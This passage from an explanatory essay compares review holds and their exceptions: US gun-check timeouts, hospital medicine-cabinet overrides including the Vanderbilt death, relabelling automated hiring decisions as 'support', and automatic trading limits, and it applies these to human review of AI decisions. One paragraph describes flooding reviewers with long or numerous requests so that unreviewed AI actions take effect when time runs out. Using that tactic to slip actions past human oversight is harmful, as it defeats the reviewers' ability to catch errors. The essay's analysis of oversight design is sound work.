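India's draft rules cancel a transfer if the trusted person hasn't approved it within an hour. American gun law has the opposite default. If the FBI hasn't finished checking a buyer after three business days, the dealer may complete the sale. The check begins with a database search rather than AI, and the decision it delays is a dealer's sale. But the FBI has run this system since 1998, and hundreds of thousands of its checks miss the deadline every year.

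### From instant answer to deleted file

The Brady Act of 1993 requires licensed gun dealers to check whether a buyer may legally own a gun. In most states, dealers use the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), which searches three databases and returns "proceed", "deny" or "delay". In 2019, 89% of checks produced an immediate decision, according to *Delayed NICS Transfers & the Fallacy of the "Charleston Loophole"* (2021), a fact sheet from NSSF, the firearms industry's trade association.

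An FBI examiner has to research the rest. Often the databases show an arrest but not how the case ended. Or they show a conviction for a minor assault but not whether the victim was the buyer's partner, which can decide whether the buyer may own a gun. The examiner then has to ask a local court or police force, and some never reply.

Under ATF's *Sales or deliveries of firearms on and after November 30, 1998*, a dealer who submits a background check on a Thursday and hears nothing after the first "delay" response can normally sell the gun the following Wednesday at the earliest. The dealer can choose to wait longer. Walmart sells guns only to people who have passed the check, according to the gun-safety group Giffords.

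The FBI keeps working on the check until day 88, when it has to stop and delete the file. If it discovers before then that a prohibited buyer already has the gun, it asks ATF, the federal firearms agency, to retrieve the gun. By that time the buyer may have had it for weeks. Giffords cites FBI data on 2,519 such sales, in which the FBI took an average of 25 business days to determine that it should have refused the buyer.

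### Most overdue checks never get an answer

In 2022 the FBI referred at least 4,112 buyers to ATF because they had obtained guns illegally after the three days ran out. It reported no final outcome for almost 78% of the checks that overran, according to Giffords. The figures for earlier years are similar:

| Period | Checks that overran three business days | Never finished | Illegal sales discovered |
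|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to November 2021 | 1,002,274 | 734,604 | 11,564 |
| 2018 | 276,000 | 201,323 | At least 3,960 |
| Yearly average, 2015–2019 | 284,386 | 207,693 | 4,059 |

The first row comes from an NBC News story preserved in NBC News Clone's *The FBI didn't finish over 1 million gun background checks in time*, the second from Roll Call's *FBI never completes hundreds of thousands of gun checks* (2019), and the averages from Everytown's *Close the Charleston Loophole*, which argues for a stricter rule. All three used FBI data, which leave out checks run by state agencies. A check that passed the time limit did not necessarily lead to a sale, since the dealer may have waited or the buyer may have given up. The last column counts referrals to ATF, so it can include only checks that the FBI eventually finished.

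Everytown's best-known comparison is that 5.3% of overdue checks were illegal sales, against a denial rate of 1.3% for immediate answers. The 5.3% is the 4,059 illegal sales divided by the 76,693 overdue checks that the FBI finished in an average year. It leaves out late denials where the dealer had not yet handed over the gun, so the share of prohibited buyers was probably higher. The 1.3% seems mislabelled. It is probably the rate for all checks, because it is based on 102,717 denials a year, almost exactly the FBI's total for denials of every kind. *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021*, an official statistical report (Davis, Karberg and colleagues, 2025), gives a similar overall rate of 1.4%. The "four times as likely" claim is therefore valid as a comparison with the average buyer.

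Nobody knows the rate for the checks the FBI never finished. If it was also 5.3%, and dealers went ahead about as often, about 11,000 more illegal sales a year went undetected.

The other side's percentages have worse problems. NRA-ILA's *Default Proceeds Replaced by Default Infringement* (2019), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, suggests that 98.1% of the 310,232 checks that overran in 2017 involved people who could legally own a gun. That figure counts the buyer in every unfinished check as eligible. If the FBI finished about a quarter of the overrun checks, as it usually did, the 6,004 illegal sales it found that year would be nearly 8% of those it finished.

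NSSF writes in a fact sheet that only 0.7% of delayed checks in 2019 were never resolved. That figure seems to be a share of all checks instead, because 0.7% of that year's 28.4 million checks is about 199,000, close to the number the FBI normally leaves unfinished. In 2018, the FBI delayed about 11% of 8.2 million checks and never finished roughly 22% of the delayed ones.

The default also hides a shortage of examiners. Gun sales surged in 2020, and from April to July about 218,000 checks overran, more than three times as many as in the same months of 2019. WUNC's *Gun Regulation Advocates Fear More Guns Sold To Prohibited Purchasers* reports that Everytown obtained the figure through a freedom of information request. The group estimated that nearly 4,000 guns could have gone to prohibited buyers as a result. A dealer never has to wait more than three business days, however few examiners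 there are, so a shortage reduces the share of flagged buyers whose checks are finished instead of making everyone wait longer.

### Why the difficult cases run out of time

A buyer with no record usually clears at once, and one with a clear felony conviction is easy to refuse. The buyers still waiting after three business days are mostly those whose names match a record that nobody has yet managed to interpret. The default therefore allows sales to a group that is riskier than average.

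Domestic violence cases are a good example, because the examiner has to establish the relationship between buyer and victim. Everytown cites a finding by Congress's audit office that 30% of the FBI's denials for misdemeanour domestic violence between 2006 and 2015 took more than three business days. Dealers could legally have handed guns to about 18,000 people whom the FBI later found were barred from buying them.

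NSSF's counterargument relies on a denial rate that can't be right. In its data for 2013 to 2015, the FBI eventually denied 12% of the checks that overran, but 54% of the delayed checks that it resolved in time, which would mean that examiners were catching most of the dangerous buyers before the deadline. If the FBI delayed a tenth of its 8.9 million checks in 2015 and resolved 79% of those in time, as NSSF reports, a 54% denial rate would mean about 380,000 denials. Federal, state and local agencies nationwide denied a total of 226,000 applications that year, according to Davis and colleagues. The overdue group may still be less risky than other flagged buyers, but these figures don't establish it.

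### The Charleston shooting

In 2015 a white supremacist tried to buy a gun in South Carolina. He had admitted to drug possession during an earlier arrest, which made the purchase illegal, but the FBI had not completed his check after three business days. The dealer sold him the gun. About two months later he used it to kill nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston.

Gun-safety groups have called the default the "Charleston loophole" ever since. NRA-ILA rejects the name, partly because the FBI keeps checking after the sale and can send agents to collect the gun. The bureau had about two months to do that and didn't. This failure supports the argument against the default, but it also suggests that a modest extension, such as to ten business days, would not have been enough. A rule against selling without an answer would have stopped this purchase.

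The FBI's internal review makes the timing harder to judge. According to Roll Call, it found that the bureau concentrated on checks it could complete quickly and paid "little attention" to those that had passed three days. With a later deadline, examiners might have kept working on his check. The default affects reviewers as well as buyers, because finishing a check seems less urgent once the sale can go ahead without it.

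### Should the sale go ahead or not?

Either default makes mistakes when the time runs out. If the sale goes ahead, some prohibited buyers get guns. If it doesn't, some eligible buyers lose a lawful purchase. Cancelling does less harm on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × D

where p is the share of expired cases in which the decision would be wrong, L is the harm of letting a wrong decision take effect, and D is the harm of blocking a right one. With p at 5.3%, the sale should lapse if arming a prohibited buyer is, on average, at least 18 times as bad as turning away an eligible one.

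Gun-safety groups would say it is obviously worse than that, even though many prohibited buyers would presumably never shoot anyone. Gun-rights groups don't accept that the two harms can be traded off against each other. They consider the purchase a constitutional right, so the government has to justify each delay, and they would rather see better records and more funding for the FBI.

They also object to an open-ended hold on practical grounds. If no sale could proceed without an answer and the FBI still deleted unfinished checks after 88 days, around 208,000 buyers a year would wait nearly three months and never get an answer. If 5.3% of them were ineligible, about 197,000 eligible buyers would be blocked with no decision to contest.

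A dispute in Virginia, where the limit is five days, illustrates the fear that officials could delay checks on purpose. *Head of FTC Accuses Virginia State Police of Slow-Walking Background Checks* (Edwards, 2026), published on a gun-rights site, reports that in June 2026 the head of the Federal Trade Commission accused the state police of stalling checks before a ban on some firearms took effect. A rush to buy before the ban could also explain the delays. But if sales were held until checks were finished, with no time limit, an agency that wanted to block sales could do so by leaving the checks unfinished.

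Everytown counts 22 states that have closed or limited the loophole. California allows up to 30 days for the check, while Colorado, Oregon, Utah and Washington forbid the sale until it is complete. Since 2024, Washington has also required its state patrol to report every year on the average time between a request and the final decision, according to the Washington State Patrol's *Firearms Background Check Annual Report 2025* (2025). This makes slow checks easier to notice, although an average gives little information about the longest waits.

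When the checking system fails, the two defaults have opposite effects. *Hackers Target FBI Database Used to Vet Gun Buyers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a hack of an FBI crime database halted gun checks in Washington in November 2026. Since dealers there can't sell without a completed check, an outage blocks eligible buyers along with prohibited ones. Under the federal default, dealers could complete any sale already on hold after three business days, even if the outage kept examiners from looking at it.

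One compromise is to let the buyer force an answer. The House of Representatives' *Enhanced Background Checks Act of 2025* (2025), a bill before Congress, would let buyers petition if their checks don't clear immediately. Another is to stop deleting the records of unfinished checks. Giffords' *Promulgate a regulation requiring maintenance of all incomplete background check records* (2020) proposes that the FBI keep each record until it reaches a decision. That would show how risky these buyers are, which both sides currently have to guess, but the government would also hold files on many people who have done nothing wrong.

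### Ten days for buyers under 21

Congress changed the deadline for younger buyers in 2022, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas. When someone under 21 tries to buy a gun, the FBI must now also contact state juvenile justice and mental health agencies and the local police. If, within three business days, the FBI finds a possible reason to refuse the sale, the hold can last up to ten business days. In ATF's example, a dealer who submits a check on Thursday the 10th could sell to an older buyer on Wednesday the 16th, but might have to wait until Friday the 25th to sell to a younger one.

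By September 2024 the enhanced checks had led to denials for nearly 900 prohibited buyers, according to Giffords. That total doesn't separate the effect of the longer hold from that of the additional records, so some of those buyers might have been denied even with a three-day limit. NRA-ILA (2024) objects that no law-abiding buyer aged 18 to 20 can now get an instant answer, because the outside agencies aren't set up to reply instantly. The sale can still go ahead if the ten days pass without a denial. The provisions expire in September 2032 unless Congress renews them.

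### How far this applies to decisions made by AI

An organisation that holds AI decisions for review faces the same choice, and the same formula applies. If software proposes to delete a customer's photos and nobody reviews the case in time, the proposal should lapse, because keeping the photos a little longer costs almost nothing. If it proposes to pay a benefit, cancelling the payment when time runs out could leave a family without money because the organisation was short of staff.

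However, the finding that overdue cases are riskier than average may not carry over to AI decisions. A gun check takes a long time because something in the buyer's record needs explaining, which is itself a sign of risk. An AI system can be wrong about a case that looks simple, and a reviewer may approve its decision in seconds. The cases that run out of time might therefore just be the longest ones. The organisation would have to review a random sample of expired cases to find out, which the FBI can't do once it has deleted the files.

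The causes of delay also differ. More examiners would have helped in the 2020 surge, but they can't speed up a county court's reply. The reviewer of an AI decision often already has the whole file, so a high expiry rate more likely means that the organisation employs too few reviewers.

Manipulation could be a bigger problem with AI than with gun purchases. A gun buyer has little control over how quickly a court finds an old record. But if unreviewed AI requests take effect when the time runs out, someone who wanted to get a harmful action past a reviewer could keep the reviewer busy until then by making the request long and complicated, or by submitting hundreds at once.

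## How do exceptions to review become the normal route?

When a time limit runs out, a decision goes unreviewed even though someone meant to review it. Exemptions and overrides let decisions skip review altogether, and the worry is that they multiply until the hold covers hardly anything.

### Six routes around a hold

Lawmakers often write the first exceptions into the draft, as the EU did when it let countries exempt police and border agencies from the AI Act's two-person check. Nobody yet has data on which decisions go wrong under the rule, so the drafters depend heavily on what the affected organisations tell them.

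People can always propose raising a rule's threshold to exempt more cases, as Indian bankers did with the payment delay that the central bank later dropped. But if a threshold stays at ₹10,000 while prices rise, the hold covers more payments each year, which gives banks a fair reason to ask for an increase.

A trusted list exempts named people, companies or actions from review. These lists mostly grow, because each new entry saves somebody time and old entries rarely cause enough trouble for anyone to delete them. A user who tells an AI agent to stop asking before it runs a certain command is adding to such a list.

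An emergency override works case by case, and its weakness is that the person judging whether a case is urgent is often the one tired of waiting for the review.

An organisation can also start calling its software "decision support" without changing the software or what its staff do. If the law covers only decisions made without human involvement, the new label may be enough to avoid the safeguards until a regulator looks at what the staff do.

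The last route is to postpone or repeal the rule. The EU's Digital Omnibus proposal would delay the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. A postponement exempts every system the rule would cover while it lasts, and companies may spend that time building products that leave no room for a review.

### How five modest exemptions add up

Each exemption applies to whatever the earlier ones have left, so the remaining shares multiply:

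coverage = (1 − first share freed) × (1 − second share freed) × …

Suppose a lender has to hold 10,000 loan refusals a month for review, and five exemptions each free 40% of the refusals that remain.

| Exemption | Refusals freed | Refusals still held | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 4,000 | 6,000 | 60% |
| Existing customers | 2,400 | 3,600 | 36% |
| Urgent applications | 1,440 | 2,160 | 21.6% |
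| Refusals relabelled as advice to staff | 864 | 1,296 | 13.0% |
| Products with a postponed start date | 518 | 778 | 7.8% |

Less than 8% of the refusals are still under review. The fifth exemption removes only 518 refusals from review, about 5% of the original total, so the people who ask for it can truthfully say it makes little difference.

It takes more exemptions to have this effect if each one is smaller. If each exempts 10% of the decisions still subject to review, coverage falls below half after the seventh. Coverage also falls less when exemptions overlap. If all five exemptions applied to the same 4,000 refusals, coverage would stay at 60%.

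### Delays get complaints, prevented errors don't

People notice when a review delays them, but they often never learn that a review has saved them from a mistake. Even Ms T, who lost £1,075 because her bank released a payment too readily, had first complained that the bank was slow.

*Nurses' perceptions of and satisfaction with the use of automated dispensing cabinets* (Zaidan, Rustom and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 403 nurses at two hospitals in Qatar who took drugs from computerised cabinets that normally wait for a pharmacist's approval. In written comments, 49 nurses disliked queuing at the cabinet, 33 disliked the restricted list of drugs they could take without approval, and 55 wanted the pharmacy to enter prescriptions faster. Although 94% of the nurses said the system helped them work more safely, a manager who wanted fewer complaints would still have had a reason to lengthen the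 list of drugs that didn't need approval.

A review that finds few errors is especially easy to cut. Suppose a pharmacist checks 1,000 orders and stops two dangerous ones. If each order waits ten minutes, the ward can accumulate about 167 hours of waiting, and it is unlikely to hear from the two patients it protected. Counting only the stopped orders also leaves out any mistakes that doctors avoid because they know a pharmacist will read the order. Whether the review justifies the wait depends on the harm it prevents, since preventing two deaths easily would but preventing two stomach upsets probably wouldn't.

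Once a class of decisions is exempt from review, nobody records the errors a reviewer would have caught, so the exemption can look like a success.

### Hospital medicine cabinets

Hospitals have long used a review hold that staff sometimes have to bypass. A machine enforces the hold, though the decision under review is a doctor's prescription rather than the output of software. Nearly all American hospitals store drugs on the ward in automated dispensing cabinets, which have computer-controlled drawers. When a doctor orders a drug, a pharmacist checks the order for problems such as an allergy or an unsafe dose. Once the pharmacist approves it, the drug appears under the patient's name on the cabinet's screen and a nurse can take it out.

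The main American accreditation standard requires a pharmacist to review a medication order before the drug is dispensed, as Miller, Shah and colleagues explain in *Evaluation of Medications Removed from Automated Dispensing Machines Using the Override Function*. The standard makes exceptions when a doctor or similar practitioner personally controls the whole process, and when a delay would harm the patient. For urgent cases, automated dispensing cabinets have an override that lets a nurse take certain drugs before a pharmacist has seen the order.

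Override rates were fairly low in two hospital studies of automated dispensing. Nurses at a Saudi hospital used the override for 1.9% of removals over three months in 2022 (Said, Joosub and colleagues, *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets*, 2024). In a Spanish hospital unit, 401 of 6,845 removals in June 2025, or 5.9%, were overrides (Aguasca Adrover, Galindo San Segundo and colleagues, *Analyzing override patterns in automated dispensing systems*).

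However, many of the overrides were not for emergencies. The Spanish researchers judged only 63 of the 401 to be justified. Nurses most often used overrides to get paracetamol tablets. Fourteen overrides were for omeprazole capsules, which treat stomach acid, and none of those was justified.

In the Saudi hospital, only three of 664 overrides met every requirement. The requirements include paperwork, so this figure makes the overrides look worse than they were. About a third had no doctor's order, and nearly as many relied on a spoken order that nobody had written down. Only 11% involved a written order that was not urgent. Some of the other patients may well have needed the drug immediately.

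In *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides*, Paterson, Manning and Schmidt (2022) checked whether pharmacists in an American children's emergency department had approved overridden orders by the time nurses gave the drugs. In about 27% of overrides, the approval had come in time, so the override had gained nothing. The share of unnecessary overrides is probably higher, since nurses can also give a drug before approval when there is no hurry.

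### Why nurses use the override

In *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing cabinet*, Jung, Walsh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 54 publications and found queues, late orders and unclear lists among the causes of exceptions to review. Miller and colleagues add that nurses may believe the pharmacy is too slow, or a doctor may be demanding the drug at once.

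Faster pharmacist approval would solve only part of the problem. In the Spanish unit, 21 overrides were for drugs that a doctor had prescribed but a pharmacist had not yet approved. In 199 cases, no doctor ever prescribed the drug, so the nurses were bypassing the doctor as well as the pharmacist.

The override lists also grow. At the American psychiatric hospital that Miller and colleagues studied, drugs had been added to the list simply because staff asked for them, and the list varied from one cabinet to another. Jung and colleagues describe another hospital that reorganised its list to make it easier to maintain. The number of cabinet settings that needed upkeep fell from 5,600 to 541, but the number of drugs available by override rose from 80 to 106.

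Most overrides do no visible harm, which probably encourages the habit. A nurse who has skipped the pharmacist's check a hundred times without incident has little reason, from personal experience, to stop. Grissinger (2015), in *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology*, analysed 583 error reports from Pennsylvania, 449 of them involving medication-dispensing cabinets. Only two of the errors harmed a patient. Fewer than a quarter came from intensive care or emergency units, where one would expect most of the real emergencies. But the analysis left out clinically warranted overrides, so it can't show where nurses use overrides most. Grissinger uses the term "normalized deviance" for routinely skipping the check for convenience.

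A hospital can also exempt whole units from review, so that they no longer need overrides. American Nurse's *Successful implementation of a five-character override in automatic dispensing cabinets* describes a children's health system whose recovery and emergency units use cabinets that release drugs without waiting for a pharmacist's approval. This may be sensible for those patients. But a removal that needs no approval doesn't count as an override, so a hospital could lower its override rate by exempting the wards that override most.

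### The death at Vanderbilt

On 26 December 2017 Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was waiting for a scan and asked for something to ease her claustrophobia. A doctor ordered Versed, a sedative. The order reached the cabinet system at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist approved it at 2:49.

RaDonda Vaught, the nurse who went to fetch the Versed, typed "VE" under Murphey's name and found nothing. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' analysis, *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider in Wake of Another Tragic Neuromuscular Blocker Event*, explains that the cabinet was searching by generic name, which for Versed is midazolam. At 2:59 Vaught used the override, typed "VE" again and chose the first result, vecuronium. This drug paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

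Vaught didn't read the name on the front of the vial and missed the warning on its cap. She injected the drug and left without monitoring the patient. Someone found Murphey unresponsive about half an hour later, and she died the next day.

The pharmacist had finished the review ten minutes before Vaught bypassed it, so a faster review would not have helped. Vaught used the override to get around a confusing search screen, and it gave her access to a drug that nobody had ordered for this patient.

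Vaught told the state nursing board that "Overriding was something we did as part of our practice every day." A former colleague called by the prosecution supported her account, testifying that all the hospital's nurses were experiencing delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to get past them (KFF Health News, *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death*). A nurse educator in the unit also called overrides common (Advisory Board, 2022). Vaught said that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days (Becker's Hospital Review, *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides*). The hospital has neither confirmed nor denied that its staff widely used overrides to cope with the delays.

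Prosecutors called Vaught's override reckless and said she had ignored several chances to notice the mistake. In 2022 a jury convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect, and she received three years' probation. A state investigator testified that the health department thought the hospital bore a "heavy burden of responsibility", but the state did not penalise the hospital.

Inspectors for CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, also faulted the hospital. Their *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) says the hospital's failure to reduce the risk of medication errors had put all its patients in immediate jeopardy. Vecuronium was on the hospital's list of especially dangerous drugs, but ISMP notes that the hospital had no specific precautions for taking it out by override.

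After the death, the hospital removed vecuronium from the override list but kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug. Emergency teams may need it immediately to insert a breathing tube, and officials judged a delay the greater risk. ISMP accepts that such exceptions can be necessary. It recommends storing these drugs in sealed boxes or emergency kits, and having a second person check certain drugs when a nurse takes them by override.

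### Programmes that cut overrides

Most of the hospital's other changes relied on staff being more careful. *Analysis of an Academic Medical Center's Corrective Action Plan* (Stolte, Siwy and colleagues, 2024) classified 76% of the measures as low-leverage, meaning they depended heavily on people's behaviour, and put only 8% in the most effective category.

Training can work, though that criticism seems reasonable. *Implementation of Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) Initiatives to Reduce Medication Overrides* describes a 60-week programme in the surgical intensive care unit of an American veterans' hospital. The hospital taught nurses one to one, introduced an override list and restricted who could override. Overrides of the main drugs studied, mostly controlled drugs and antibiotics, fell clearly after the teaching and stayed lower. Neither the list nor the restrictions significantly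 changed overrides of those drugs overall, although the restrictions did reduce overrides of one common form of fentanyl, a strong painkiller.

After researchers began tracking all drugs in November 2019, the unit's monthly override rate fell from 7.63% to 2.90%, or 473 fewer overrides per 10,000 removals. The study covered only one unit, and it ended in February 2020, too soon to show whether the lower rate would last for years.

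Miller and colleagues had less success with a short list. Their hospital cut its override list to 23 drugs and made it the same on all four cabinets. There were only 59 overrides from May to July 2006, but nine involved an error, including two wrong drugs and two wrong doses. The pharmacy was open around the clock, so the overrides weren't due to it being closed.

The nurses at that hospital also skipped other checks more often when they used the override. They normally scanned 97% of drugs and patients' wristbands before giving a dose. After an override, they scanned only 63% of the drugs and 58% of the wristbands. The hospital responded by cutting the list further and requiring nurses to select a medical reason before the cabinet opened.

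Better software can remove one reason for overriding. Since Murphey's death, the two largest makers of drug cabinets have changed their search functions, including by requiring users to type more than two letters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nurse convicted in patient's death turns fatal drug error into a cautionary tale* (2026). Many hospitals have also extended wristband scanning to every place where patients receive drugs. A bedside scan could have caught Vaught's mistake even after the override, but the hospital had not yet introduced scanning in its radiology department.

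### Calling a decision "support"

Unlike a nurse who uses a cabinet override, an employer that relabels an automated decision may leave no record. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asked employers how they used software that scores job applicants and reported its findings in *Meaningful human involvement*. Most employers said the software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. The evidence indicated that, in practice, these employers were using it to make solely automated decisions.

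One of the regulator's case studies shows how this happens. Software rates each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can read every candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all of the scores but concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber candidates' answers and rejects the red candidates after a glance. The regulator treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

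Suppose 500 people apply, and the software marks 50 green, 100 amber and 350 red. If the manager properly reads all the green applications and half of the amber ones, a person has reviewed 100 applications, or 20%. The 350 applicants whom the software marked for rejection have had no real review, but an employer that counted clicks as reviews would report 100% coverage.

The label matters because British law gives people a right to human intervention only when a decision is solely automated. A rejected candidate who believes a manager made the choice may never ask for human intervention. The regulator tells employers either to review every candidate properly or to accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. Many employers seem to have openly chosen automation. The regulator cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking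 company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

### Environmental reviews and public comment

Two American government procedures have a longer record of exceptions. They are only an analogy, because officials make the decisions and the reviews can take months or years.

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. An agency can avoid a detailed study by using a categorical exclusion, which covers a class of actions that normally have no significant effect. In 2014 Congress's audit office reported an official estimate that about 95% of environmental reviews were categorical exclusions and fewer than 1% were full environmental impact statements. The auditors also found that most agencies didn't routinely track how often they used the exclusions.

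Agencies do a great deal of routine maintenance, and requiring an impact statement for every repaired roof would be absurd, so the 95% figure doesn't prove that the exception has defeated the rule. That depends on how many harmful projects end up in the excluded classes.

In 2009 regulators used a categorical exclusion when they approved BP's plan for an exploratory well in the Gulf of Mexico. The well blew out a year later, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. The exclusion dated from the 1980s and may have been reasonable then, but riskier deepwater drilling had since become widespread. A fuller environmental review might not have prevented the engineering failures, but it could have made the agency think harder about a large spill.

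Federal agencies must also normally publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before making it final. They can skip this step for "good cause" if taking it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Congress's audit office found in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules and about 44% of other rules without a prior proposal between 2003 and 2010. Agencies cited good cause for an estimated 77% of those major rules, or about 27% of all major rules.

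Nearly two-thirds of major rules still went through the normal procedure, but the remaining share is large for an exception. Some of those remaining rules had to meet deadlines set by Congress. Agencies often asked for comments after issuing a major rule this way, though they didn't always respond to them. By then the rule was usually final, so people who objected were in much the same position as a rejected job applicant who asks for a review.

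### When is an exemption a sign of learning?

An organisation that starts by holding every decision for human review will find that some kinds hardly ever go wrong. Exempting those is sensible and gives reviewers more time for the rest. But the share of decisions reviewed also falls when review is being eroded, so you can't tell the two apart from that figure alone.

Suppose a hold covers 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong, and an exemption frees 4,000. If the exempt decisions include only four of the errors, reviewers still see 98% of the errors while doing 40% less work. But if the organisation exempted those decisions because the customers affected complained loudly, and the decisions are no safer than the rest, they will include about 80 errors, and reviewers will see only about 60% of the total.

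As exemptions accumulate, the gap widens between the share of decisions that reviewers see and the share of errors they see. If five successive exemptions each remove 40% of the remaining decisions from review but only 2% of the remaining errors, reviewers see less than 8% of the decisions but 90% of the errors. If each exemption removes 40% of both, reviewers see less than 8% of both. The first result requires very good information about risk, which most organisations lack when they write a rule.

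One exception to review seems to have worked at a hospital in Incheon, South Korea. *Impact of a Hospital Information System-Integrated Automated Dispensing Cabinet on Medication Use* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated dispensing cabinet in the hospital's emergency department. Pharmacists may review a prescription before or after the nurse takes the drug, so no one has to wait for them. But the cabinet releases only drugs prescribed for that nurse's patients, and the hospital keeps narcotics and other high-risk drugs out of it.

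Reported medication errors in the department fell from 41 in the six months before the cabinet came into use to 14 in the six months after. Errors with drugs stocked in the cabinet fell from 13 to two, while errors with other drugs barely changed, from 11 to 10, which makes it more likely that the cabinet was responsible and not just a general drop in reporting during the pandemic. The typical time from prescription to delivery also fell, from about 47 minutes to four.

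The comparison doesn't show that a pharmacist's prior review is useless. Before the hospital installed the cabinet, nurses who needed a drug immediately took it from a storage room without a pharmacist's confirmation. The cabinet replaced that informal exception with a more controlled one. None of the reported errors in either period harmed a patient, so the study also provides little evidence about rare disasters such as Murphey's death.

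### What to measure

The most useful number is the error rate among exempt decisions. An organisation can estimate it by fully reviewing a random sample of them. The exemption makes sense if that rate is too low to justify holding those decisions for review.

A small sample can't establish that errors are very rare. If reviewers examine 300 exempt decisions and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. They would need roughly 3,000 decisions without an error to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.1%. These figures assume that the reviewers notice every error. Where a single mistake can kill someone, even 0.1% may be too high, and the organisation would need other evidence, such as knowledge of what each drug can do.

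It should repeat the sample, because an exempt class can become riskier without anyone changing the rule, as happened with offshore drilling. Fraudsters will also look for exempt classes.

The time of each step can show whether an override was necessary. Under the test that Paterson and colleagues used, which would also work for a bank or a benefits office, an override was unnecessary if the reviewer would have finished before the decision was needed. A growing share of unnecessary overrides suggests a habit, while a rise in overrides during a real emergency doesn't. ISMP advises hospitals to check overrides daily and to look each month at the pattern by drug, user and location. A hospital-wide average could hide one ward where nurses override constantly because its software has broken down.

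An organisation that is learning from its errors will sometimes remove an entry from its trusted list, as Vanderbilt did with vecuronium. A list that has only ever grown suggests that the organisation has been listening mainly to requests for speed.

### Where exceptions have stayed rare

The hospital figures suggest that exceptions do not always take over. Nurses work under pressure and have an override available, yet at the Saudi and Spanish hospitals they used it for fewer than 6% of removals. The cabinet helps keep overrides rare by locking away drugs that are not on the list and recording who took what. The normal route can also be quick. The pharmacist at Vanderbilt took two minutes, and few people will break a rule to save that much time if they know the drug is ready.

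These rates cover only cabinets that require a pharmacist's review, so they leave out wards that a hospital has exempted altogether. A low rate is also a poor guide to how well nurses use the exception. The Saudi hospital stayed far below its 5% limit, but almost none of its overrides met all of its rules. Said and colleagues concluded that the limit was too lenient and recommended a much lower one, along with a team to monitor overrides. Monitoring is probably more important, since a nurse can take the wrong drug just as easily at a hospital with a 1% override rate.

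## What is used instead where a person cannot decide in time?

A pharmacist who approves an order in two minutes is fast enough for most patients. Share trades and missile interceptions are often over sooner than that, so people decide in advance what the software may do and review individual cases only afterwards, if at all.

### Why nobody reviews single stock orders

A trading program can send an order and cancel it within a fraction of a second. American regulators' database of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail, takes in hundreds of billions of entries on a busy day. Many entries describe steps in handling the same order, but reviewing 100 billion entries in a day, at one second each, would still take about 4.6 million people working six productive hours.

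More staff would not solve the problem, because an order goes out of date while it is held. Suppose a dealer offers to sell shares at $50.00, good news raises their value to $50.20, and the dealer's software tries to withdraw the offer. If a regulator held that cancellation for a minute, other traders would buy at the old price and the dealer would lose 20 cents a share. Dealers would protect themselves by offering everyone worse prices.

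American rules rely on automatic limits instead:

| Control | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's checks (Rule 15c3-5) | An order breaks a limit that the broker has set | The broker's system blocks the order |
| Price band for a single share | The price moves too far from its average over the past five minutes, usually 5% for large companies and 10% for others | Exchanges refuse trades outside the band, and pause the share for five minutes if it stays at the edge for 15 seconds |
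| Market-wide halt, levels 1 and 2 | The S&P 500 share index falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | The index falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |

### The 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. The two main market regulators published a joint report that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. It traces the fall to an already nervous market and one large sale. A fund company used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster as other computers raised that volume by passing the same contracts back and forth.

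An automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in those futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed. The pause interrupted a chain of programs reacting to one another and gave buyers a chance to return, though it was too short for anyone to investigate anything.

Many individual shares had no such control. Some traded at a penny, and others at $100,000. Afterwards the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash. The market-wide halts did not take effect because they then required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by about 9%.

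Price bands address the penny trades. If a large company's shares have averaged $50 over the past five minutes, exchanges will not execute a trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. The lower market-wide thresholds, which took effect along with the bands in 2013, address a general fall in prices.

The bands can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015 they triggered almost 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds, mostly in the first hours of trading. Many were exchange-traded funds, whose prices depend on the shares they hold. Traders struggled to value a fund while some of the shares it held were paused, which made further pauses more likely.

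### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator for share trading, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. A broker must set a credit or capital limit for its trading in advance, and its system must block any order that would exceed it. It must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier ones. The broker has to review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

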